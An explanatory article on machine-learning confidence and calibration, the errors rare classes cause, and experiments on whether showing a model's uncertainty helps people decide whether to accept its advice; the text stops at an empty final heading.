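# Communicating a Model's Uncertainty to the People Who Decide, and Why Rare Cases Distort It

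## Confidence, calibration and rare cases

Many machine learning systems advise a person who makes the final decision. The system is typically a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes. It might propose a diagnosis for a scan or a species for a photograph of a leaf, and a doctor or botanist accepts the proposal or looks further. Since no classifier is always right, that person needs to know how far to trust each proposal, so the system usually shows a probability next to it. The probability helps only if it is roughly correct and the person acts on it sensibly. It is least reliable for rare kinds of cases, because the model had few examples to learn from and its developers had few to test it on.

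### Where the number comes from

A model's *confidence* is the probability it gives that its own prediction is correct. In most neural network classifiers the number comes from a softmax output. The last layer of the network produces one raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest share, here the first, with a confidence of 0.67.

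The calculation does not compare 0.67 with how often such predictions come true. It only rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 across the listed classes. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus. Because "neither" is not on the list, the network might output 0.15 and 0.85, and the user sees an 85% confident answer that cannot be right. The example is hypothetical, and the same review cites work in which softmax confidence flags unfamiliar inputs reasonably well, at least for deep networks on data with little noise. So a softmax output might be a good probability, but somebody has to test whether it is.

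### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, a share p of its predictions with confidence p is correct. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The model is overconfident if only 65 are correct and underconfident if 95 are.

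Nobody can check this exactly, because confidence is a continuous number and hardly any two predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins (all those between 0.8 and 0.9, for instance) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram, on which a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one figure:

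ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while another 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 68% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038. Each bin is weighted by its share of the predictions, so a large error on a small group of cases has little effect on the total.

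Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were badly overconfident. On a benchmark of 100 image classes, a 5-layer design from 1998 had an average confidence that nearly matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. That result is nine years old, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the question for newer families of models. Developers have to measure whether their particular model is overconfident today.

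Good calibration is also weak evidence that a model is useful. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model can ignore its input and still be perfectly calibrated, if it gives every patient the same probability of disease and that probability equals the disease's *prevalence* (the share of all patients who have it). Such a prediction doesn't help a doctor tell which patients are more likely to have the disease.

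### Chance and ignorance

A well-calibrated 50% can mean different things. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts coin flips. The model may output 50% for heads because the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. In the second case, 50% is an average over the two coins and is wrong for each.

The fair coin illustrates *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from noise or chance in the case itself. More data of the same kind would not reduce it. More data could reduce the uncertainty about the two biased coins, which is *epistemic* because it comes from a lack of data or knowledge. The boundary between the two types depends on which measurements the model is given. Fakour and colleagues explain that two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. The aleatoric uncertainty then falls,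 but the epistemic uncertainty rises because the same number of examples has to cover a larger space, which leaves more gaps.

A single softmax output doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model doesn't know, from uncertainty due to chance. One way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions disagree. The difference matters to the person deciding because people can sometimes supply knowledge the model lacks, but they can't predict chance outcomes such as a fair coin toss. In rare kinds of cases, much of the uncertainty is likely to be epistemic because the model has seen so few of them.

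### When to accept advice unchecked

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer causes a loss of 100 and checking an answer causes a loss of 20, in whatever unit suits the problem, and that a check always finds the truth. Let p be the chance that the advice is right. Accepting the advice unchecked causes an average loss of 100 × (1 − p), while checking always causes a loss of 20. Accepting is at least as good as checking when 100 × (1 − p) ≤ 20, which means when p is at least 0.8. The average loss from accepting is 10 at p = 0.9 and 40 at p = 0.6, compared with 20 for checking.

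The same threshold follows from Chow's rule (1970), which applies to classifiers that may decline to answer (*abstention*). If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the classifier should answer only when the probability of its most likely class exceeds 1 − c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use c = 0.2, which again gives a threshold of 0.8. They stress that the decision depends only on whether the probability exceeds the threshold, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

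Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, start from the general formula for two possible decisions and two possible outcomes. Let decision 1 be accepting and decision 0 be checking, let outcome 1 mean that the advice is right, and write Uᵢⱼ for the value of decision i under outcome j. The threshold is

t = (U₀₀ − U₁₀) / (U₀₀ − U₁₀ + U₁₁ − U₀₁)

With U₁₀ = −100, U₁₁ = 0 and a value of −20 for checking under either outcome, the threshold t is 80/100, or 0.8. If the person who checks still gets the answer wrong with probability e, the value of checking falls to −20 − 100e and the threshold falls to 0.8 − e. Checkers could well make such errors on rare cases, because human experts haven't seen many of them either.

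How much a calibration error matters depends on where the user's threshold lies. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it states 0.85, a user who applies the threshold accepts the output at an average loss of 30, compared with 20 for a check. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the extra loss from such a mistake is the distance between the true accuracy and the threshold, multiplied by the denominator of the formula above (here 100). The extra loss is zero whenever the stated confidence and the true accuracy fall on the same side of the threshold. A model that states 0.99 and is right 82% of the time therefore has a bigger calibration gap but causes this user no extra loss, because both figures are above the threshold.

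### A calibrated model that fails on rare cases

Real collections of cases are often *long-tailed*, meaning that a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have very few. A class with many training examples is a *head class* and one with few is a *tail class*. People also use "long tail" in a separate sense, for unusual examples within any class. An *atypical example* is a correctly labelled example unlike most others in the training data. For instance, a photograph of a common daisy that has lost its petals is hard to classify even though the daisy is a head class.

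Take a model that states a confidence of 0.90 on every one of 1,000 cases, with the costs as before.

| | Cases | Right | Share right | Cost of accepting all | Cost of checking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 870 | 91.6% | 8,000 | 19,000 |
| Rare | 50 | 30 | 60% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Together | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and gives a confidence of 0.90, so it is perfectly calibrated overall and its ECE is zero. A user with a threshold of 0.8 accepts all of its advice and incurs a loss of 10,000. But the advice is right on only 60% of the rare cases, well below the threshold, so the user should have checked those. Accepting the advice on common cases and checking it on rare ones would have reduced the loss to 9,000.

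*Recalibration*, adjusting a trained model's confidences to better match observed accuracy, cannot recover the difference because the confidences already match. Changing the threshold doesn't help either, since any threshold accepts all 1,000 cases or none. The problem is that the model gives the same confidence to cases with different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting error the *grouping loss* and illustrate it with cancer risk. Among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a risk of 0.6, everyone in one subgroup might have cancer, while only 20% of another do. The later paper proves that recalibrating and then applying the cost threshold is the best anyone can do with the confidence score alone, so doing better requires information about the case itself.

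The figure of 9,000 also assumes that the user can tell which cases are rare before knowing the answer. If "rare" refers to the true class, the user doesn't know it, or they wouldn't need the model. The user can see that the model has proposed a rare class or that the picture looks odd, but both are imperfect signs.

### Why rare classes are hard to assess

Developers can address this by measuring accuracy separately for each class and showing users the separate figures, but the shortage of examples that makes a rare class hard to learn also makes its accuracy hard to measure. If a data set holds ten photographs of a rare orchid and the developers train on eight, they have two left for testing, so the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

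Fifty test cases give a better estimate of accuracy than ten, but the estimate is still imprecise. With 6 right out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval for the true accuracy runs from about 31% to 83%, so the developers cannot tell which side of the 0.8 threshold the class falls on. With 30 right out of 50, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%, and with 870 out of 950, from about 90% to 93%. Calibration is harder to measure than accuracy because the test cases have to be divided among the confidence bins. Fifty cases spread over ten bins leave an average of five in each.

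More data from the same source helps less than one might expect. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that if a class has very few examples, the developers have a small-sample problem however large the whole training set is. Resampling, by repeating rare examples or dropping common ones until the classes are balanced, adds no information about the rare class. Imbalance in the training data also shifts the model's confidences, and *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that miscalibration gets worse as the imbalance grows.

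The usual measures don't make up for this. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux distinguish *classwise* calibration, which requires the probabilities for each class to be right separately, from *top-label* calibration, which pools all classes and checks only the confidence in the predicted class. Classwise calibration is stricter but hard to estimate with few samples per class, so machine learning researchers commonly settle for top-label calibration. ECE as defined above is a top-label measure. Even if someone computed separate gaps for the common and rare cases in the 1,000-case example, weighting them by frequency would hide the problem. The result, 0.95 × 0.016 + 0.05 × 0.30, is about 0.03, which looks good even though the model is off by 30 percentage points on every rare case.

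Researchers often don't check calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a popular technique that adds synthetic examples of rare classes to the training data, and none of the 71 empirical studies in its corpus reports a calibration measure.

### What people should do with the advice

*Appropriate reliance* means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust a system fully and never notice its mistakes.

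Measuring reliance takes care because a person who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same answer alone. About half of the studies in the review therefore look only at informative disagreements. Participants answer, see the advice and may revise their answer. One measure is the share of cases in which people switch from a wrong first answer to correct advice. Another is the share in which they keep a correct first answer despite wrong advice.

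von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used these measures to study training imbalance. They had 46 lay participants in Britain tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart from lists of symptoms, with advice from two models. One model had learned from equal numbers of each disease. For the other, dengue made up about 90% of the training cases. This second model scored 95.0% on its own training data, which sounds excellent until one notices that answering "dengue" every time would have scored about 90%. On a test set with the diseases in roughly equal numbers it scored 73.2%.

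Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong answers from each model, so both looked equally accurate. They switched to correct advice in 55% of the relevant cases on average with the balanced model, but in only 12% with the unbalanced one. They also kept their own correct answers more often with the unbalanced model (75% against 58%). The authors think people noticed the lopsided errors and stopped listening, even to good advice. But the instructions had described dengue as very rare in Europe, so part of the effect may simply be that participants reasonably used this information to reject repeated dengue diagnoses. The tool showed no confidence figures, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have helped.

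The definition of appropriate reliance judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person could not know at the time. In the 1,000-case example, a user who accepts all the common cases and checks all the rare ones follows the policy with the lowest expected loss, yet the 80 times she accepts wrong advice all count as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and separating two sources of loss: following the advice too often or too seldom, and failing to tell good advice from bad. A confidence figure should mainly help people tell good advice from bad, provided the figure differs between the two.

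### The argument for showing uncertainty

Bhatt and colleagues made an early and influential case that developers should show users a model's uncertainty. Work on transparency had concentrated on explaining the reasons for a model's output, but they argued that people given an explanation may still be unable to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the information the task requires. A doctor who sees an uncertainty estimate can rely on the model where uncertainty is low and look harder where it is high. Developers can use the estimates too, since high epistemic uncertainty on some group of patients suggests that the training data contained too few of them. The estimates must be calibrated, because otherwise they mislead people, and the aim is appropriate trust, which sometimes means less trust. Bhatt and colleagues also warned that people tend to overweight low probabilities and underweight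 high ones, and that research on how uncertainty estimates affect users of machine learning had only just begun. Five years later, the evidence is still thin in places. Raees and Papangelis list showing a model's uncertainty among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, but they base this on a single study. The nine cases that follow test the argument by examining either how people use the estimates or whether the estimates should be shown.

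## Showing people a model's confidence in income and rent predictions

Bhatt and colleagues expected people who see a model's uncertainty to rely on the model where it is reliable and to check more carefully where it is not. Researchers have mostly tested this on members of the public, who use a model's help to predict things such as incomes, rents and exam results. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, confidence scores led people to rely on the model more when it was more accurate, but their decisions did not improve. In another, people moved their estimates towards the model's however uncertain it looked. In a third, decisions improved slightly.

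### Incomes: better-placed trust, no gain in accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to guess whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and years of education. It also showed how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000, which gave the workers some of the background knowledge a real decision-maker would have.

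After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 more. In each, they gave their own answer, saw some information from the model, chose either their own answer or the model's as final, and then learned whether each had been right. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2. The researchers varied three things, which gave eight conditions of nine people each. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten the model is correct on similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the rest had to decide whether to use it without seeing it. Half worked with a model that lacked marital status, the most important attribute, and knew that they had this information and the model didn't.

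The researchers checked that the model was well calibrated. They also drew the cases evenly from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so that uncertain cases came up more often than in a random draw. On these cases, the model was right 75% of the time, and participants working on their own were right 65% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues measured trust by behaviour, mainly by how often people switched to the model's answer when it differed from theirs. In the blind conditions, where people couldn't see the model's prediction, switching meant handing the case over to the model. Without confidence scores, people switched about as often when the model was sure as when it wasn't. With scores, they switched more often when confidence was above 80% and, it seems, a little less often when it was below 60%. The pattern held even in the blind conditions. The scores therefore affected reliance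 as Bhatt and colleagues had hoped, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw them and people who didn't.

The researchers' explanation is that people did poorly on the same cases as the model. Participants were less accurate than the model in all five confidence bands, including the lowest, so those who relied on their own judgement when the model was unsure were using the less accurate of the two. Participants usually already agreed with the model when it was confident, so there were few answers to change.

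With only two possible answers, if the person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. So the model's lead in accuracy equals the share of cases in which only the model is right, minus the share in which only the person is right. If the model leads in every band, it is right in most of the disagreements in every band, and the best simple policy is to accept its answer every time. A confidence score can't improve on that policy unless the person knows which of her own answers are good. The earlier example of accepting or checking advice assumed a check that always found the truth, but here the only alternative to the advice was a guess with a 65% chance of being right.

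The same identity implies that the expected gain in accuracy is small. If people switch more often, and the extra switches fall at random among the disagreements, accuracy rises by the increase in the switch rate times the model's lead. With a lead of 10 percentage points, a 20-point rise in switching adds 2 points of accuracy. The experiment compared 36 people who saw scores with 36 who did not, at 40 decisions each. Even if all those decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points either way, so the null result rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

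In a second experiment, nine more people saw an explanation of each prediction instead of a confidence score. Bars showed how much each attribute had raised or lowered the prediction. The switch rate stayed flat across confidence levels, as it had for people who saw only the prediction, even though an explanation without any strong bars could in principle warn people that the model is unsure. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Bhatt and colleagues' complaint that explanations leave people unable to judge whether a model is wrong.

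### Rents: agreement whatever the uncertainty

In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked participants to estimate the monthly rent of seven hypothetical apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from the floor area and the number of bedrooms. Participants then saw an estimate from a simple regression model fitted to 75 real listings and could revise their own.

One group saw only the model's estimate. Four other groups also saw a curve showing how probable different rents were. The curve was a narrow bell (standard deviation $80), a wide bell (standard deviation $250), lopsided, or two-peaked. The estimate was always at the curve's mean. This is an odd place for it on the two-peaked curve, because the mean lies between the peaks, where the probability is very low.

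People who saw a curve ended up closer to the model's estimate than people who saw none, by $49 on average (p = 0.004). Those who saw the narrow curve ended up closest, but even those who saw the wide or two-peaked curves were closer than those who saw none. Differences among the five groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the size of people's revisions did not differ significantly between groups.

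In the first version of the paper, from 2020, McGrath and colleagues had 95 participants and concluded that uncertainty is an effective tool for persuading people to agree with a model. The latest version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, has 190 participants, 95 from universities and 95 from the recruitment platform Prolific. The main finding held in the larger sample, but McGrath and colleagues made their conclusion more guarded and now recommend such curves as potentially useful aids to "be used with caution".

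The 52 people in the larger sample with a strong background in machine learning behaved differently. They revised their estimates most when they saw the narrow curve, and reacted to the other curves much as they did to no curve, which is closer to how people should respond to the curves. The remaining 138 people showed no clear pattern. The comparison is fragile because each group included only 8 to 15 of the experts.

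The experiment's design limits what it can show about good decisions. The apartments were hypothetical and had no true rents, so the experiment measured agreement with the model, not accuracy. The researchers also drew the curves by hand to have the shapes they wanted to study. In the practice round, the model missed the true rent by $84, $40 and $510. The narrow curve brought people closest to the model, even though a miss of $510 is more than six standard deviations on that curve and should almost never happen.

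Each participant also saw the same kind of curve for all seven apartments. Someone in the wide-curve group never saw a narrow one, except on the tutorial page, and had no reason to trust the model more on one apartment than on another. In the income experiment, confidence varied from case to case, so people could compare a 9 out of 10 with a 6 out of 10. This difference may largely explain the finding that people agree with the model "regardless" of its uncertainty. Perhaps a curve that never changes mainly makes the model look sophisticated.

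### A small improvement with carefully checked estimates

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier results conflicted because nobody had made sure that the uncertainty estimates were good. They recruited 445 people for an experiment with three data sets. Participants judged whether someone had a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a course. One group had no help, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with its uncertainty. Everyone made 40 decisions and learned after each whether it was right.

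The uncertainty estimates came from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For each case, the researchers made 100 copies with a little random noise added, ran the model on all of them, and took the range that contained 95% of the predicted probabilities. A wide range means small changes to the case alter the prediction.

People were much more accurate when they saw the model's prediction than when they had no help. Adding the model's uncertainty raised accuracy further, by a smaller amount that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers also tracked their accuracy more closely, and they took no longer to decide. A follow-up experiment with 600 people compared four ways of showing the uncertainty and found no difference among them. Every group in that experiment saw the uncertainty, so only the first experiment provides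 evidence that showing it helps.

Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to check their estimates, and they warn that without those answers the method would be "reckless and naive". Developers of a working system don't have the true answers, so they couldn't build the same thing. The check itself is also weaker than it sounds. It relies on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0):

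B = (1/n) Σᵢ (y − pᵢ)²

Here y is the true outcome and pᵢ is the probability the model gave for the i-th noisy copy. The researchers report that correctly predicted cases scored below about 0.25 and wrongly predicted cases scored above it. But a probability of 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, so a correct prediction, whose probability is on the right side of 0.5, falls below 0.25 almost by definition. An overconfident model would show the same pattern. A reliability diagram would have been better evidence that the estimates were calibrated.

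### What happens when the scores are wrong

Testing the effect of inaccurate confidence scores requires changing the scores while keeping the model's accuracy fixed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, with 126 people who guessed in which of three cities a photograph was taken. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

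| Average displayed confidence | Share who adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was too high, people accepted more wrong advice, and when it was too low, they rejected more right advice. Either way, they lost around two-fifths of the benefit that calibrated scores gave. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Both groups' trust ratings were no different from those of the calibrated group.

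Li and colleagues tested whether warning people would help in a second experiment, with 126 new participants. During a practice phase, they told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, gave feedback after each photograph, and summarised the AI's overall performance. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. Participants accepted wrong advice from the overconfident AI less often, but they also rejected its right advice more often, and overall results did not improve significantly.

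People who were warned that the scores were too high lowered their trust in everything about the AI, including its accuracy, which was still 70%. A user who knows that the scores are 10 points too high could, in principle, just subtract 10. The comparison has weaknesses, because the warned and unwarned participants were in separate experiments and the warning came with feedback. Still, it suggests that correcting the scores before anyone sees them probably works better than telling users to correct for them.

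*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports a compatible result with real classifiers. The 135 participants sorted blurred and distorted photographs into 16 classes with help from one of three classifiers. One classifier was worse than people at the task, one was about as good, and one was better. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no significant difference with the middle one.

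The worst classifier also had the largest calibration error. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that its scores misled people, but they can't separate this effect from that of its low accuracy. The comparison between groups is also complicated because the confidence group learned the classifier's next most likely choices. They saw its probabilities for all 16 classes as shades of green, while the others saw only its top choice.

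*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The advice carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles where the researchers call the confidence well calibrated and by 2 points where they call it miscalibrated.

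However, Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They call advice calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it is right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Calibration as defined earlier is a property of many predictions together. A perfectly calibrated model still gets a tenth of its predictions at 0.9 wrong, and Fregosi and colleagues would class those as miscalibrated. They therefore compared a label that always correctly indicates whether the advice is right with a label that always indicates the opposite.

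The definition also makes some of the findings overlap. Among wrong advice, "miscalibrated" and "high confidence" cover the same puzzles, so the figures for how often people gave up a correct answer for wrong advice are identical in both categories. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and different puzzles were used for the two kinds of advice. The result still matters for anyone who displays a confidence score, because people accept confident advice more readily even when it is wrong, and every real model is sometimes wrong with high confidence.

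*Too Sure for Our Own Good* cites Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that exaggerating a model's confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) includes the same result in its review of a literature it calls relatively under-explored. The arithmetic of the income experiment shows how this could happen. If people too often reject advice from a model that predicts better than they do, anything that makes them accept more of it helps. There is also a proof that calibrated confidence can be insufficient for good decisions.

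### Why the experiments disagree

The quality of the estimates matters a good deal. Li and colleagues changed only the displayed scores, and both errors did harm. But quality can't explain why showing uncertainty helped in Marusich and colleagues' experiment and not in the income experiment, because the income model was well calibrated too.

Sample size is a more likely reason. The test statistic that Marusich and colleagues report implies an improvement of about 0.27 standard deviations, measured against the spread in accuracy between people in the same condition. If the true effect in the income experiment was that large, a study with 36 people in each group would find a significant result only about one time in five, so the two findings may not conflict.

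| Experiment | People | Did uncertainty vary from case to case? | Feedback after each case | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, incomes | 72 | Yes | Yes | Reliance followed confidence, no significant change in accuracy |
| McGrath and colleagues, rents | 190 | No | No | More agreement with the model |
| Marusich and colleagues, first experiment | 445 | Yes | Yes | Small gain in accuracy |
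| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, photographs | 135 | Yes | Yes | Gain with the best classifier, loss with the worst |

Whether participants got feedback doesn't explain the differences in results well either. They got it in the income experiment and in the studies by Marusich and colleagues and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, and the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss to a gain. Participants in Li and colleagues' first experiment reacted strongly to confidence scores without feedback, though people did seem to need feedback or an outright warning to notice that the scores were inaccurate. The rent experiment gave no feedback after practice, so its participants couldn't learn that a prediction with a narrow curve deserved no more trust than one with a wide curve.

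The argument that people must bring different knowledge is only partly right, because uncertainty helped in Marusich and colleagues' experiment even though people and the model had the same information. But the people it helped had been less accurate than the model. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw uncertainty were more accurate than the predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone. The rest would have done at least as well by copying the model. Showing uncertainty can bring people closer to the model's accuracy just by leading them to reject less of its good advice. To beat the model, they have to be more accurate than it on some cases and know which ones.

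Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage by hiding marital status from the model but not from them, which made no difference to how much they trusted the model. Hiding it lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point, from 84% to 83%, so the other attributes must have carried most of the same information, and knowing marital status gave people little advantage. A fair test would need people whose extra knowledge is useful where the model is weak. None of these experiments looked at rare kinds of cases, where the model might make errors that such knowledge could correct.

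### Numbers, curves and labels

In their follow-up experiment, Marusich and colleagues varied the form of the display. They predicted that a range would work better than a single probability and that a dotplot (a picture in which each dot stands for an equal share of the probability) would work better than a needle, but neither prediction came true.

Studies of other decisions, which McGrath and colleagues review, are less uniform. In a farming game based on weather forecasts, Greis and colleagues (2016) found that players earned more when they saw the uncertainty, and the most when they saw a simplified picture instead of the full distribution. Roulston and colleagues (2006) asked people to decide when to salt roads against snow, and found that error bars increased their profits but explicit probabilities did not increase them further. When Fernandes and colleagues (2018) had people decide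 when to leave for a bus, every display helped them improve with practice, and dotplots gave the most consistent results.

Leffrang and Müller (2021), in a study partly prompted by the rent result, found the reverse. They showed people forecasts of how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy. The more prominent the uncertainty in the picture, the less willing people were to follow the forecast. So displaying uncertainty doesn't always increase agreement. People may respond differently to a curve around a single price than to a band that widens across a chart.

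Fregosi and colleagues chose verbal labels over percentages because earlier researchers had treated a confidence of 75% as high in one study and as medium in another. A label is easier to read, but calculating when to check advice requires comparing the model's confidence with a threshold, and a user can't compare "high" with 0.8. The income experiment expressed confidence as a number of times out of ten, which seems a reasonable compromise for that purpose, though none of these experiments tested it against the alternatives.

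### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Organisations sometimes withhold uncertainty for fear of looking unreliable. The best evidence on this comes from research on communication with the public, not on machine learning. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 experiments that compared messages with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 studies had null results. The seven studies without major flaws in method also showed no overall effect. Most of the experiments used made-up communicators, so the result may not apply to institutions that people already know and like or dislike.

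The meta-analysis measures trust in whoever provides the information, not whether people made better decisions with it. Zhang and colleagues' results show that trust and decisions don't always improve together. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. A numeric range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but didn't change trust in its source. When a model advises people, a small loss of trust in its uncertain figures is roughly what one would want.

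The kind of uncertainty reported may slightly affect credibility. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) drew on 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found that admitting epistemic uncertainty raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12.

Wording makes a bigger difference. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* combines four experiments in which people read a figure with a numeric range, with a verbal statement that it was uncertain, or with neither. The verbal statement raised people's sense of uncertainty by 0.88 standard deviations, and the range raised it by 0.43. The range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, so a developer who wants to show doubt without losing much trust has some reason to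 prefer numeric ranges to verbal hedges.

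## Why a calibrated confidence can still mislead the person who uses it

Confidence displays have helped people in some experiments and not in others, perhaps partly because a calibrated number can be wrong within subgroups, as it was for the rare cases in the earlier example. A decision-maker's own opinion also divides the cases into subgroups. When a model's confidence is 0.6, the true share of positive outcomes might be well above 60% among the cases she is doubtful about and well below it among those she is sure about. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a calibrated number can therefore prevent anyone who trusts higher numbers more from making the best decisions. They also gave a stronger requirement that avoids the problem.

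### Four groups of patients

Their setting has a yes-or-no outcome and a yes-or-no decision. For example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient, and the outcome is positive if the patient would benefit. The model gives a probability b of a positive outcome. Before seeing b, the doctor has her own confidence h that the outcome is positive, on a scale with a few levels. In this section, "confidence" means confidence that the outcome is positive, not that a prediction is correct. A model that gives a 70% probability that treatment won't help therefore has b = 0.3. The doctor may also have information that the model doesn't, such as what the patient told her.

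Suppose the doctor is either sure or unsure that a patient will benefit, the model states a confidence of either 0.6 or 0.4, and each of the four combinations has 100 patients.

| Share who benefit | Doctor sure | Doctor unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Model states 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's own confidence is informative, since 55% of the patients she is sure about benefit, compared with 45% of the others. But among the patients she is sure about, more benefit when the model's confidence is 0.4 than when it is 0.6.

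This could happen if the doctor is sure for different reasons in different cases. When the model's confidence is 0.6, she may be sure because of signs on the scan that the model also detected, so her opinion adds little to the model's estimate. When the model's confidence is 0.4 and she is still sure, she probably knows something important that isn't on the scan.

Now suppose that, compared with no treatment, treating a patient who benefits gains 45 and treating one who doesn't loses 55. By the threshold formula, treatment is worthwhile when the chance of benefit exceeds 55/100, or 0.55. The doctor should treat the unsure patients at 0.6, for an average gain of 15 each, and the sure patients at 0.4, for an average gain of 5 each. The total gain is 2,000. She should not treat the sure patients at 0.6, because treating them would lose an average of 5 each.

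A doctor who trusts higher numbers more can't follow this policy. If she is equally sure about two patients and treats the one at 0.4, she also treats the one at 0.6. The best she can do is treat everyone except the patients at 0.4 she is unsure about, which gains 1,500.

How far the doctor falls short of the best policy depends on the sizes of the possible gain and loss. With a gain of 40 and a loss of 60, the threshold is 0.6, and the best policy gains 1,000 while the doctor who trusts higher numbers more can gain nothing. If the two amounts are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and she does not fall short, because either decision about the sure patients at 0.6 then has the same expected value. In this example, the problem only arises for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7.

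### What alignment requires

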